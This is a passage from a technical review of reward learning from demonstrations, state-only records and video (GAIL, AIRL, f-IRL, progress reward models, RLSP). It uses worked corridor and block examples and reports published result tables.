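The covariance uses only the learner's own trajectories, so it provides little guidance when the learner never comes near the demonstrator's states. To address this, Ni and colleagues mix in an equal share of the demonstrator's recorded trajectories when available. This biases the gradient, but the bias disappears as the learner's distribution approaches the demonstrator's. The algorithm can also work without a demonstrator. For a simulated two-jointed arm, they specified how often the fingertip should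 be at each position, using a bell curve around the goal.

Under the model, matching states is no weaker than matching behaviour if the true reward depends only on the state. Suppose two noisy agents have different rewards that depend only on the state, and they visit every state equally often. Each of these rewards then has the same expected value for both agents. Each agent maximises its own reward plus an entropy bonus, so neither can have less entropy than the other, and their entropies must be equal. Both policies are therefore optimal for both rewards with the bonus included, and since each reward has only one optimal policy, the agents follow the same policy. If the environment also meets the condition about chains of linked states, that policy determines the reward up to a constant, as Ni and colleagues state in their theorem.

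Ni and colleagues tested whether the method had learned a usable reward by freezing that reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. They used four simulated bodies that had to run forwards, and gave each method the states from one demonstration. The figures below are shares of the demonstrator's return under the true reward, and the f-IRL figures are averages over three divergences.

| Method and policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
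|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, new policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, new policy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL, original policy | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, original policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The older method's reward did about as well as f-IRL's. On Ant, the new policies outperformed the ones trained alongside the reward, which suggests that the original policies fell short because of their training, not a poor reward. This is tentative, because each of the original figures comes from only three runs. The test was also easy, since the new policies had the same body, environment and kind of training algorithm as the originals, though some other learned rewards still fail it.

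### GAIL and the contest between reward and policy

The adversarial methods avoid solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every change to the reward. They alternate small updates to the reward and the policy, which amounts to a zero-sum contest over a single number:

E_E[r] − E_π[r] − σH(π) − ψ(r).

E_E[r] and E_π[r] are the demonstrator's and the learner's expected returns under the reward r, H(π) is the entropy of the learner's policy, and ψ(r) is a penalty that keeps the reward within bounds. Updates to the reward increase the objective by raising the demonstrator's expected return relative to the learner's, and updates to the policy reduce it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a study of imitation with several agents, uses this form with costs in place of rewards.

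Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon showed in 2016 that solving for the best reward given each policy removes the reward from this contest. In the version that *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates, only the entropy term and a distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's state-action distributions remain. The penalty ψ determines which distance. Anyone who wants only the policy can therefore minimise the distance directly.

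Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a penalty under which learning the reward amounts to training a classifier, and the distance becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The classifier D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator, and the policy receives more reward when this probability is higher. GAIL needs the demonstrator's actions because the classifier takes them as input.

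In the corridor, a classifier that looks only at states would at first score cell 4 at 0.80 and cell 3 at 0.67, which rewards the learner for moving right. As the learner visits these cells more often, their scores fall. Once the learner visits a state exactly as often as the demonstrator, a visit to that state is equally likely to have come from either, so the best possible output is 0.5. A fully converged classifier therefore outputs 0.5 in every state that the two visit. Because this reward is constant, a new policy trained on it would not learn to prefer any of these states over the others.

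GAIL's classifier thus measures the remaining difference between learner and demonstrator, which disappears when training succeeds. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which set out to make GAIL more efficient, acknowledges that its rewards may not correspond to a true reward but describes them as useful for matching the two distributions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that matching the distributions constrains where the policy goes but does not make a separately fitted Q-function satisfy Bellman's equation at each state and action. To recover a reward, a method has to impose the equation explicitly.

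Stopping training before convergence does not solve the problem. Ni and colleagues tried to learn a reward that would make an agent starting in one corner of a square room cover the room evenly. Such a reward has to increase with distance from the corner, because distant places are harder to reach. The rewards from f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL had this shape, but GAIL's classifier did not and would not produce even coverage.

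Faraz Torabi, Garrett Warnell and Peter Stone adapted GAIL to state-only data in 2018. In their method, GAIfO, the classifier takes pairs of successive states, (s, s′), without actions. Pairs matter because single states carry no information about order. For example, a demonstrator that walks clockwise round a ring of six cells spends a sixth of its time in each, as does a learner that walks anticlockwise. A classifier can distinguish the two from pairs of states but not from single states. No reward on single cells could explain the preference for clockwise either, so the earlier argument that matching states is enough does not apply.

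Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, compared the two kinds of classifier on ten simulated control tasks with one demonstration each. GAIfO, whose classifier used state transitions, did better than a similar method whose classifier used single states.

### AIRL's split classifier

Fu and colleagues kept the contest but changed the classifier so that a reward would survive it. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses

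D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)],

where π is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the program already knows. Only f has to be learned. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Added up over a trajectory, this is the total of f plus an entropy bonus, so the learner solves the maximum-entropy problem with f as its reward.

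The classifier D still outputs 0.5 at convergence, but this now means that exp(f) equals π(a | s). By then π is the demonstrator's policy, so f equals log π_E(a | s), which varies across actions and can serve as a reward. However, it is a trivial estimator because it only restates the policy.

AIRL therefore splits f into a reward and a shaping term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, Fu and colleagues prove that g converges to the true reward and h to the value function, each up to a constant. The shaping ends up in h, which the user discards. In a test on small random environments with 16 states, where leaving one state earned a reward of 1, g matched the true reward after they removed the constant. When they let g depend on the action as well, it again contained shaping. They wanted a reward that would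 still work after the dynamics change, and also tested it on an ant with two disabled legs.

AIRL needs actions even when g looks only at states, because the classifier has to evaluate π(a | s) for the action that the demonstrator took. On ordinary imitation tasks, with 50 demonstrations, Fu and colleagues measured these average returns over five runs:

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
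|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, reward on states only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

With the full reward, AIRL matched GAIL, so learning a reward did not make the imitation worse. An earlier design that classified whole trajectories failed on every task except Pendulum, because its classifier overfitted.

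Three years later, Ni and colleagues could not get AIRL to work, even after a great deal of tuning, and they cite two other groups that had similar trouble. The policy trained alongside the reward earned 0.19 of the demonstrator's return on HalfCheetah, 0.01 on Hopper, and 0.00 on Walker2d and Ant. A new policy trained on the HalfCheetah reward scored −0.03.

Their version used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original, restricted the classifier to states, and had between 1 and 16 demonstrations instead of 50. The number of demonstrations probably doesn't explain the gap, since the scores were the same with 1, 4 and 16. Restricting the reward to states probably explains part of it. In Fu and colleagues' own experiments, that restriction halved AIRL's return on HalfCheetah, but they still reached 71 per cent of the demonstrator's return on Ant. At the least, AIRL's success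 depends heavily on implementation details.

Ni and colleagues also found a theoretical weakness in AIRL, whose gradient agrees with the maximum-entropy gradient only if the current policy is already optimal for f and matches the demonstrator's. Until both conditions hold, AIRL gives the learner's samples the wrong weights and may converge to a different solution.

### Methods without a contest

Adversarial training is often unstable. Jain and colleagues had to add a gradient penalty, a decaying learning rate and a special optimiser to stabilise the adversarial methods they tested. Progress is also hard to judge from the classifier's output, since a score near 0.5 can mean that the learner is good or that the classifier is bad. Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022) point out in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* that, as a result, nobody can tell which of the many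 policies saved during training is the best without the true reward.

Several methods replace the classifier with something that the program can compute directly or learn without an opponent:

| Method | Data from the demonstrator | Reward for a step | Does the reward change as the learner improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition-density matching | state pairs | how probable the step is for the demonstrator, with corrections | yes |
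| Successor-feature matching | states | how far the step reduces the current gap in visits | yes |
| Optimal transport | state pairs | minus the distance to matching steps in the record | yes |
| SR-Reward | states and actions, including the next action | how much time the demonstrator goes on to spend in familiar places | no |

Boborzi and colleagues fit a probability model to the demonstrator's state pairs before training begins. The learner receives a higher reward for steps that are more probable under the model, and two correction terms account for the environment's randomness and the learner's own choices. With these terms, every update reduces the same quantity, the KL divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's transitions. The program can estimate this divergence without the true reward, and a user can keep the policy with the lowest estimate.

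Successor-feature matching, the method of Jain and colleagues, is closely related to maximum-entropy IRL. It describes each state by a list of features φ(s) and uses successor features ψ, which are the expected discounted future totals of those features under a policy. The reward of a state is φ(s) · (ψ_E − ψ_π), where ψ_E is for the demonstrator and ψ_π is for the learner, so a state has a high reward if the demonstrator accumulates its features faster than the learner does. If each corridor cell is its own feature and there is no discounting, the coin-tosser's first rewards are −0.25, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, the same as the maximum-entropy updates in the earlier table. Maximum-entropy IRL adds these values to a reward that it keeps, whereas successor-feature matching uses them as the reward and recalculates them as the learner changes. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the reward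 is zero everywhere.

The method imitated well. With one state-only demonstration per task, it scored on average 16 per cent higher than its competitors, two of which had access to actions. It did almost as well with a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, while the adversarial methods got worse. One weakness of the comparison is that Jain and colleagues had to write their own version of GAIfO.

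Optimal transport deals with a learner that is nowhere near the demonstrator. In the corridor, the classifier gives cells 0, 1 and 2 the same score of zero, so it cannot tell a learner that stepped left and came back from one that went left twice. Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, pair up the learner's steps with the demonstrator's so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Each step then earns minus its distance from its partners. If the distance between two steps is the number of cells between their starts plus the number between their ends, and each of the two steps has a weight of one half, the four possible trajectories earn:

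| Cells entered | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 0 |
| 3, 2 | −1 |
| 1, 2 | −3 |
| 1, 0 | −4 |

The learner gets a sensible ranking from the first attempt, without a learned model. This relies on distance in the state space measuring similarity well, which is reasonable to expect for joint angles and positions but not for raw pixels.

Chang and colleagues used the states of a single demonstration to train learners that came close to the demonstrator's return on every locomotion task they tried and matched or outperformed f-IRL. Matching single states instead of pairs of consecutive states did not hurt performance on most tasks, but it caused a large drop on Walker2d. The reward for a step depends on the rest of the learner's trajectory, which determines the part of the demonstration that the step is matched to, so the method does not produce a fixed function of the state that another learner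 could reuse.

*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that produces a fixed reward function. The method learns the demonstrator's successor features from recorded demonstrations alone, without running a learner in the environment, and uses the length of their vector as the reward. States and actions score highly if they lead to features that the demonstrator often encounters later. Learning these features requires each state and action together with the next state and next action, so video without recorded actions is not enough.

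For the demonstrator who walks from cell 0 to cell 4 and stays there, with γ = 0.9, one feature per cell and actions left out, the calculation gives:

| Cell | True reward | True value V | SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.56 | 6.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.46 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The learned reward resembles the value function much more than the true reward. This makes it easy to learn from, since each step towards cell 4 earns more reward than the last. But it measures where the demonstrator spends time, whatever the reason, so a demonstrator who stopped in cell 4 from exhaustion would produce the same numbers.

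A neural network may also give high rewards to states and actions absent from its training data. To prevent this, Azad and colleagues add noise to the recorded states and actions, and train the network to give the altered versions lower rewards the further they are from the originals. This only works close to the recorded states and actions, so they recommend the method for learners that train on stored data and do not explore.

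Azad and colleagues tested SR-Reward on such learners, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly an expert's score. With one of their two algorithms, a simulated hand that hammers a nail scored 117 with SR-Reward, 71 with the true reward and 114 by copying the recorded actions. The corresponding scores were 104, 78 and 77 for opening a door, and 74, 84 and 71 for the Walker2d task. Azad and colleagues take the results on the simulated hand as a sign of how hard it is to design good rewards manually. But copying also beat the true reward on the hammer task, so SR-Reward may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to the demonstrations. Its advantage over copying was clearer when a robot arm had to turn a tap, where SR-Reward scored 52 and copying scored 20. For each run, they kept the policy with the highest true return during training, which someone without the true reward could not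 do.

### Pretraining the policy and the reward together

When a record includes actions, adversarial imitation can start from a policy that copies them. In practice this has done little to speed up learning, because the policy tends to deteriorate as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to the reward, which starts out random. The first updates therefore train an already good policy on a random reward. In the corridor, a learner that already walks right would turn back if that reward happened to favour cell 1.

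They prove a bound on how far the learner's return falls short of the demonstrator's. One term depends on how much the initial policy differs from the demonstrator's, and another on how inaccurately the initial reward measures the demonstrator's advantage over the initial policy. Copying the demonstrator's actions makes the first term small but does not change the second.

A reward that differs from the true one only by potential shaping is enough to reduce this error, because it measures the difference between two policies just as well. Under the maximum-entropy model, the trivial estimator, log π_E(a | s), is such a reward. Xu and colleagues therefore train one policy to copy the demonstrator, then use it as the initial policy and its logarithm as the initial reward.

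A copied policy goes wrong over long runs because each small mistake leads it to less familiar states, where it makes more. Xu and colleagues argue that this does not much affect the reward, because the program only looks up the probability of one action at a time. But the problem reappears in their bound. With pretraining, the part of the bound due to the reward shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but it contains a factor C, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the copied policy visits a state to how often the demonstrator does. C is very large if the policy drifts into states the demonstrator rarely visits. The overall bound improves on the one for ordinary adversarial imitation once the number of demonstrations reaches about CH√(|S||A|)/K, where H is the length of an episode, K the number of updates, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions.

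On eight simulated control tasks, the method learned at least as fast as the best earlier methods, and on four of them it came close to the demonstrator's performance with far fewer steps in the environment. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining, and less stable on two tasks. Each comparison used three runs. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states, while the experiments used neural networks in continuous environments. After pretraining, the usual adversarial training keeps changing the reward as the learner changes, so the benefit is faster learning of a policy that imitates the demonstrator.

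## Learning a reward from the order of frames in video

The state-matching methods need states that a program can compare, and video contains only images. But video is by far the most plentiful kind of record. DROID, one of the larger collections of robot demonstrations, holds about 350 hours. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such collections with the large amount of ordinary video, which shows people handling objects, making progress and recovering from mistakes, but has no action labels or rewards.

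If a video ends in success, a later frame probably shows the task closer to completion than an earlier one, so elapsed time can stand in for the missing reward label. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as the most common way to label progress without human annotators.

A film of the walk from cell 0 to cell 4 of the corridor has five frames, labeled by time as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These labels rank the cells in the same order as the true values do, but the true reward is zero until the last cell. The labels therefore approximate a value function rather than a reward, and only if the demonstrator heads straight for one goal. The method supplies the information that state pairs lack by assuming that the video shows a success and that every moment of it helped.

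### A dropped block

Suppose a robot putting a block in a bin drops the block at frame 6, picks it up again and finishes at frame 10. The usual label for frame t of a video with T frames is t/T. The last column of the table lists a different label, which adds a quarter of a point each for gripping, lifting, carrying and releasing the block, and subtracts the points for any step the robot undoes.

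| Frame | What it shows | t/T | Progress by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | block on the table, hand empty | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | block on the table, hand empty | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | block gripped | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | block lifted | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | block over the bin | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | block on the table, hand empty | 0.6 | 0 |
| 7 | block gripped | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 8 | block lifted | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 9 | block over the bin | 0.9 | 0.75 |
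| 10 | block in the bin | 1.0 | 1 |

Labelling frames by elapsed time scores the dropped block at frame 6 higher than the block over the bin at frame 5. It also scores gripping the block 0.3 the first time and 0.7 the second. If the camera had stopped at frame 6, T would be 6 and the drop would have the top label of 1. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that dataset builders usually avoid this last problem by leaving out failed attempts or labelling them zero throughout. With either approach, the model never learns what partial success looks like.

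The errors can partly cancel, because a model that receives one frame at a time and minimises squared error will average the labels of frames that look alike. Trained on this video alone, it would give 0.3 to the block on the table, then 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to the next three stages and 1 to the block in the bin, which is the right order. This works only if the image does not show how far into the video it comes. A model that also receives the earlier frames can count them, and will then reproduce the label of 0.6 for the drop.

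### Regression on elapsed time

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, apply time labels on a large scale. They take eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and label them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The videos come from 20 robot datasets, two datasets of people handling objects, and two simulators. They use these labels to adapt a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to three separate jobs. One version scores the progress in an image, another judges whether the task is complete, and the third picks which of two frames is closer to the goal.

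The progress model predicts time poorly. Adaptation reduced its average error from 0.378 to 0.302, but always predicting 0.5 would give an error of only 0.273 if the test frames cover the eleven times evenly. The scores were more useful for comparing states. On attempts by a simulated robot, they matched the simulator's own signals in 80 per cent of pairwise comparisons.

Wu and colleagues then used the scores to fine-tune an existing policy on simulated tasks that the reward model had not been trained on. The policy's success rate rose from 55.6 to 58.9 per cent. Fine-tuning with the simulator's true reward gave 60.7 per cent, and using the vision-language model without adaptation gave 54.4 per cent. The gain is uncertain because they trained only one policy per reward, and success rates varied by two or three points between evaluation runs.

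The results on physical robots are clearer. The scores determined which of 60 recorded attempts per task the robot copied. Success rose on all four tasks: from 38 to 57 per cent for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl, 43 to 55 for stacking a can on a cube, 47 to 62 for opening a drawer, and 8 to 88 for pulling a tissue from a box. Scores from the unadapted model raised success with the tissue to 95 per cent but lowered success with the drawer to 18. The procedure also cut some attempts off shortly after their highest score, which would remove much of the harm from a late drop in the scores.

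### The likelihood of the next frame

An older mechanism does without progress labels. VIPER, which Escontrela and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on videos of experts to predict each frame from the ones before it. The reward for a step is the log-probability that this model gives to the frame that actually follows:

r = log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ).

VIPER gives an agent a high reward when the agent's video continues the way an expert's would. This resembles the transition-density matching of Boborzi and colleagues, but uses images instead of states and omits their correction terms. VIPER reached expert-level control on simulated bodies, Atari games and robot-arm tasks. *RL from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Models* (2026) extends the method to expert videos that look different from the agent's surroundings by adding a second model that translates the agent's images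 into the experts' domain.

Likelihood measures how typical a step is, not how much it helps. If the experts sometimes pause, it is very easy to predict that one motionless frame will follow another, so an agent can earn a good reward by doing nothing. Expert videos also contain few dropped blocks, so frames of a robot bending down to retrieve one may be as improbable as the drop itself. *MiraBench* (2026) gives an example of how strongly successful training videos can shape a prediction. When the instruction described a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, the video model generated a clean lift.

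### Comparing clips with one demonstration

The third mechanism learns whether two short clips show the same kind of change. XIRL, a method for transferring rewards between bodies, relies on a related alignment of videos. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, train their Reference-Anchored Reward Model on ordinary videos with no robot data. For each five-frame clip a, the program takes other clips from the same part of the video as positives. The negatives are clips from other parts of the video, clips from other videos, and clips from the same part played backwards. The model g scores how well two clips match, and training minimises

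−log [ Σ exp(g(a, p)/0.1) / (Σ exp(g(a, p)/0.1) + Σ exp(g(a, n)/0.1)) ],

with sums over the positives p and negatives n. A reversed clip contains exactly the same images as the original, so the model can tell them apart only by the direction of the motion.

For a new task, the user supplies one successful demonstration. The program cuts it into overlapping clips and labels each with its position in time. The method therefore still relies on time order, but only within this one video. During training, the program finds the demonstration clip that best matches the robot's last few frames. If the match is above a confidence threshold and comes later in the demonstration than any previous confident match, the robot receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it receives 0 and its recorded progress does not change.

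With a clean demonstration of the block task, the robot in the ten-frame video would earn a reward of 1 at each of frames 3, 4, 5 and 10. It would earn nothing for the drop or for repeating the lift, but it would keep what it earned before the drop.

Yang and colleagues tested the reward on nine simulated tasks, where it had the best overall success rate, and on four physical tasks. The table gives successes out of 30 after 90 training attempts. Robometer (*Robometer*, 2026) is a reward model trained on about a million robot trajectories with time labels and comparisons between attempts.

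| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer's detailed reward was worse than a simple success-or-failure signal on the hand-over task. RARM helped most with folding, where the robot completes a fold so rarely at first that it can learn almost nothing from the success signal.

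The policies also had to recover in simulation after the robot's arm was displaced. After a 10-centimetre displacement, success fell from 96 to 79 per cent with RARM and from 49 to 35 per cent with Robometer. At 20 centimetres, success with each fell by about half, so RARM's advantage there came from its higher success rate without displacement. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive tasks are difficult for the method, because the same view occurs at several points in the demonstration.

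### Stalled and failing attempts

A robot in training mostly fails, and models that learned from successful videos tend to score its failures too highly. Liu and colleagues report that Robometer's scores matched human-checked labels on the order of two frames 80 per cent of the time in successful attempts but 63 per cent in unsuccessful ones. In one of their examples, a robot lifts a fork and drops it outside the box. The correct score falls from 70 per cent to 0, while Robometer's stays at 71. But *Robometer* includes examples in which the model's score falls sharply after a robot drops or spills something, so the model can detect some failures.

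The problem also occurs in models that weren't trained on time labels. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general Google model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

Standard tests can miss such mistakes because many measure how well the scores follow the order of the frames. In the ten-frame example, a program that counts frames has a rank correlation of 1 with time, while one that gives the correct progress by stage has a correlation of only 0.71 because its scores reflect the drop.

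*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* therefore provides a benchmark, ReSTEP, with targets that fall during mistakes. It contains 3,156 recordings of a robot turning parcels or scanning medicine bottles, 263 of them with mistakes such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Annotators marked the frames in which each mistake happens. The target rises steadily within each stage of the task, falls during a mistake, and then climbs at a new rate that reaches the end of the stage on time. The fall per frame is

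β = min(α, v/L),

where α is the previous rise per frame, v the progress just before the mistake, and L the length of the mistake in frames.

If the whole block video counts as one stage and the mistake lasts for frame 6 only, the target falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then rises through 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85 to 1. The block is back on the table, but the target has lost only 0.1 because progress in the formula never falls faster than it rose. The target is right to fall, but the amount is a convention. All the recordings end in success, so the benchmark tests recovery but not final failure.

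The same work introduces REMORA, a model that stores information from earlier frames and keeps several possible scores when the images are ambiguous. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain mistakes, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for SARM, an earlier model trained on the same targets. SARM ordered the frames slightly better. The choice between these two models made little difference when the targets included the mistakes.

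### Yuheng and other repairs

Yuheng, the model of Liu and colleagues, replaces time labels altogether. The user gives it a few keyframes from one successful demonstration and assigns a progress value pᵢ to each. For a new image, the model computes a weight πᵢ for each keyframe, with the weights adding up to 1, and the score is

p = Σ πᵢ pᵢ.

For an image halfway between "lifted" (0.5) and "over the bin" (0.75), the model should give each of these keyframes a weight of one half, which makes the score 0.625. It was trained on 16,321 successful, clumsy and failed attempts. Other AI models labelled these attempts by writing a list of stages for each task and then scoring every frame against it, so dropping the object lowers the label.

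Liu and colleagues also built a test set of 1,101 attempts at 90 tasks that were not in the training data. Sixty per cent of the attempts are unsuccessful. "Agreement" below is the average of three percentages: how often the model correctly orders two frames from the same attempt, how often it correctly orders two frames from different attempts, and how often its final score falls in the correct third of the scale.

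| Model | Agreement | Final score in the correct third | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng, 27 billion parameters | 75.7 | 78.7 | 9.8 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5 | 80.9 | 12.0 |
| Yuheng, 4 billion parameters | 73.3 | 74.1 | 11.3 |
| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | 63.5 | 54.6 | 22.9 |
| Yuheng 4B with time labels | 62.7 | 60.3 | 21.9 |
| Yuheng 27B with time labels | 58.5 | 50.6 | 24.6 |

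GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, received the same keyframes as Yuheng and performed almost as well. Robometer receives only a text instruction, so it has to infer how much each stage should count. Yuheng also had an advantage because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels, although people checked and corrected the test labels.

The comparison with time labels is more informative because the architecture stays the same. With time labels, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because it was better at memorising cues to elapsed time. But the versions with time labels could learn only from successful videos, so the comparison does not isolate how much of the gain came from seeing failures.

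Other fixes also give the model evidence about failure. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, 2025) learns to estimate progress from videos of people in kitchens, then lowers its scores for the robot's own attempts during training. Some earlier models learned from successful videos played backwards, but a drop played backwards shows a block rising into the hand, and *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* warns that such clips need not resemble real mistakes. *Event2Reward* (2026) instead uses annotated examples of progress stalling or being lost.

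RARM's confidence threshold needs no data from failed attempts. Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth, giving a reward of 1 each time a model's score reached a new high. The failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one under RARM, but 88 per cent as much under Robometer. Without the threshold, RARM gave the failed attempt almost twice as much reward as the successful one. A single pair of attempts is weak evidence, but removing the threshold also made learning worse in their other experiments.

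### Whether progress is a reward

A progress score measures how far along a task is, and the program must still convert it into a reward. Wu and colleagues use the score itself as the reward at every step. Suppose the score is 0.75 while the robot holds the block over the bin, and γ = 0.9. Holding the block there forever gives a return of 7.5, while releasing it gives a return of 1 if the episode then ends, so the robot does best to keep holding it. If the episode instead continues after success and the score stays at 1, releasing the block gives a return of 10 and becomes the better choice.

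Liu and colleagues propose to pay for changes in the score, plus a bonus when the score passes a threshold for success:

rₜ = γpₜ − pₜ₋₁ + bonus.

The first two terms are potential shaping, with progress as the potential. In a process that never ends, they can speed up learning, but only the bonus determines what the robot should achieve. Wrong progress scores in the middle of a task then do limited harm, as long as the score depends only on the current state, but a wrong judgement of success changes the goal. When episodes stop after n steps, the leftover term γⁿpₙ also rewards a high score in the final frame, whether or not that score reflects real progress.

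Zhang and colleagues caution that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate measure of progress can still make a poor reward. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), for example, the most accurate progress model did not consistently train better policies than a plain success signal. A model that also learned to diagnose failures gave gains of up to 24 percentage points.

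Training on a learned reward can raise a robot's success rate while also making one kind of failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer's judgement of success as the reward. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's true success signal, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 24 per cent.

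Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for training that penalises departures from the original policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original policy's probability of each attempt by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The original policy opened the correct drawer 17 per cent of the time and the wrong one 14 per cent, and otherwise mostly achieved little. Robometer gave the first two outcomes nearly the same score, well above the rest. If training doubles the weight of both relative to the rest, the correct drawer rises to 26 per cent and the wrong one to 21 per cent.

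*Robometer* recommends ending an episode when the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In the drawer task, that test accepted a larger share of the wrong-drawer failures (89 per cent) than of the successes (73 per cent). Luo and colleagues corrected the reward by redrawing the images of each attempt, with every object not mentioned in the instruction returned to its original place, and scoring the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress. After training with this reward, successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method requires a program that can redraw the scene, which is easy in a simulator but not with ordinary video.

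## Learning from a single state, an incomplete record or an unskilled demonstrator

Most of the methods described so far need a complete record of someone doing the task well. Often no such record exists, because nobody was filming, the signal dropped out, or the only people available were bad at the task. An observer can still learn something about the reward in these cases, but has to assume more about what is missing.

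### A single state

If a vase stands intact in a room that people have walked through for years, they have probably been avoiding it. Suppose someone who did not care about the vase would knock it over on one crossing in twenty. The vase would survive 100 crossings by such people with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so its survival is strong evidence that people care about it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into a method called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The observer knows the dynamics, sees one state s₀, and assumes that a noisily optimal person, Alice, has been acting for T steps. The probability of the observed state is a sum over every past that could have led to it:

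p(s₀) = Σ p(s₋T) × π(a₋T | s₋T) T(s₋T₊₁ | s₋T, a₋T) × … × π(a₋₁ | s₋₁) T(s₀ | s₋₁, a₋₁).

RLSP searches for the reward that maximizes this probability. The gradient of log p(s₀) is a weighted average of the maximum-entropy gradients for the individual pasts, where each past's weight is its probability given s₀ and the current reward. If the dynamics are deterministic, the gradient for one past is its visit counts minus the average visit counts of a learner that starts in the same state.

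For example, suppose that Alice started in cell 2 of the corridor, took four steps, and is now in cell 4. Four pasts fit. With a reward of zero everywhere and σ = 1, they are equally probable, and the first update is:

| Cells entered | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
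| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of these pasts | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Learner's average, wherever it ends | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Update to the reward | −0.63 | −0.69 | −0.38 | +0.56 | +1.12 |

Cell 3 gains reward although Alice is not there, because every past goes through it. After the update, the past in which Alice spends the most time in cell 4 becomes the most probable, so it has more weight in the next round.

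*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) interprets the observed state more directly, as Alice's choice among all the states the world could have been in. This interpretation gives the same weight to every past that ends in the observed state.

The reward that RLSP learns usually favours leaving everything as it is, so Shah and colleagues added it to a reward for the robot's task. They compared the result with the task reward alone, with a penalty for any change to the observed state, and with "relative reachability", a penalty for making other states harder to reach. The tests were small grid worlds in which the task reward usually left out something Alice cared about:

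| Environment | Task reward alone | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
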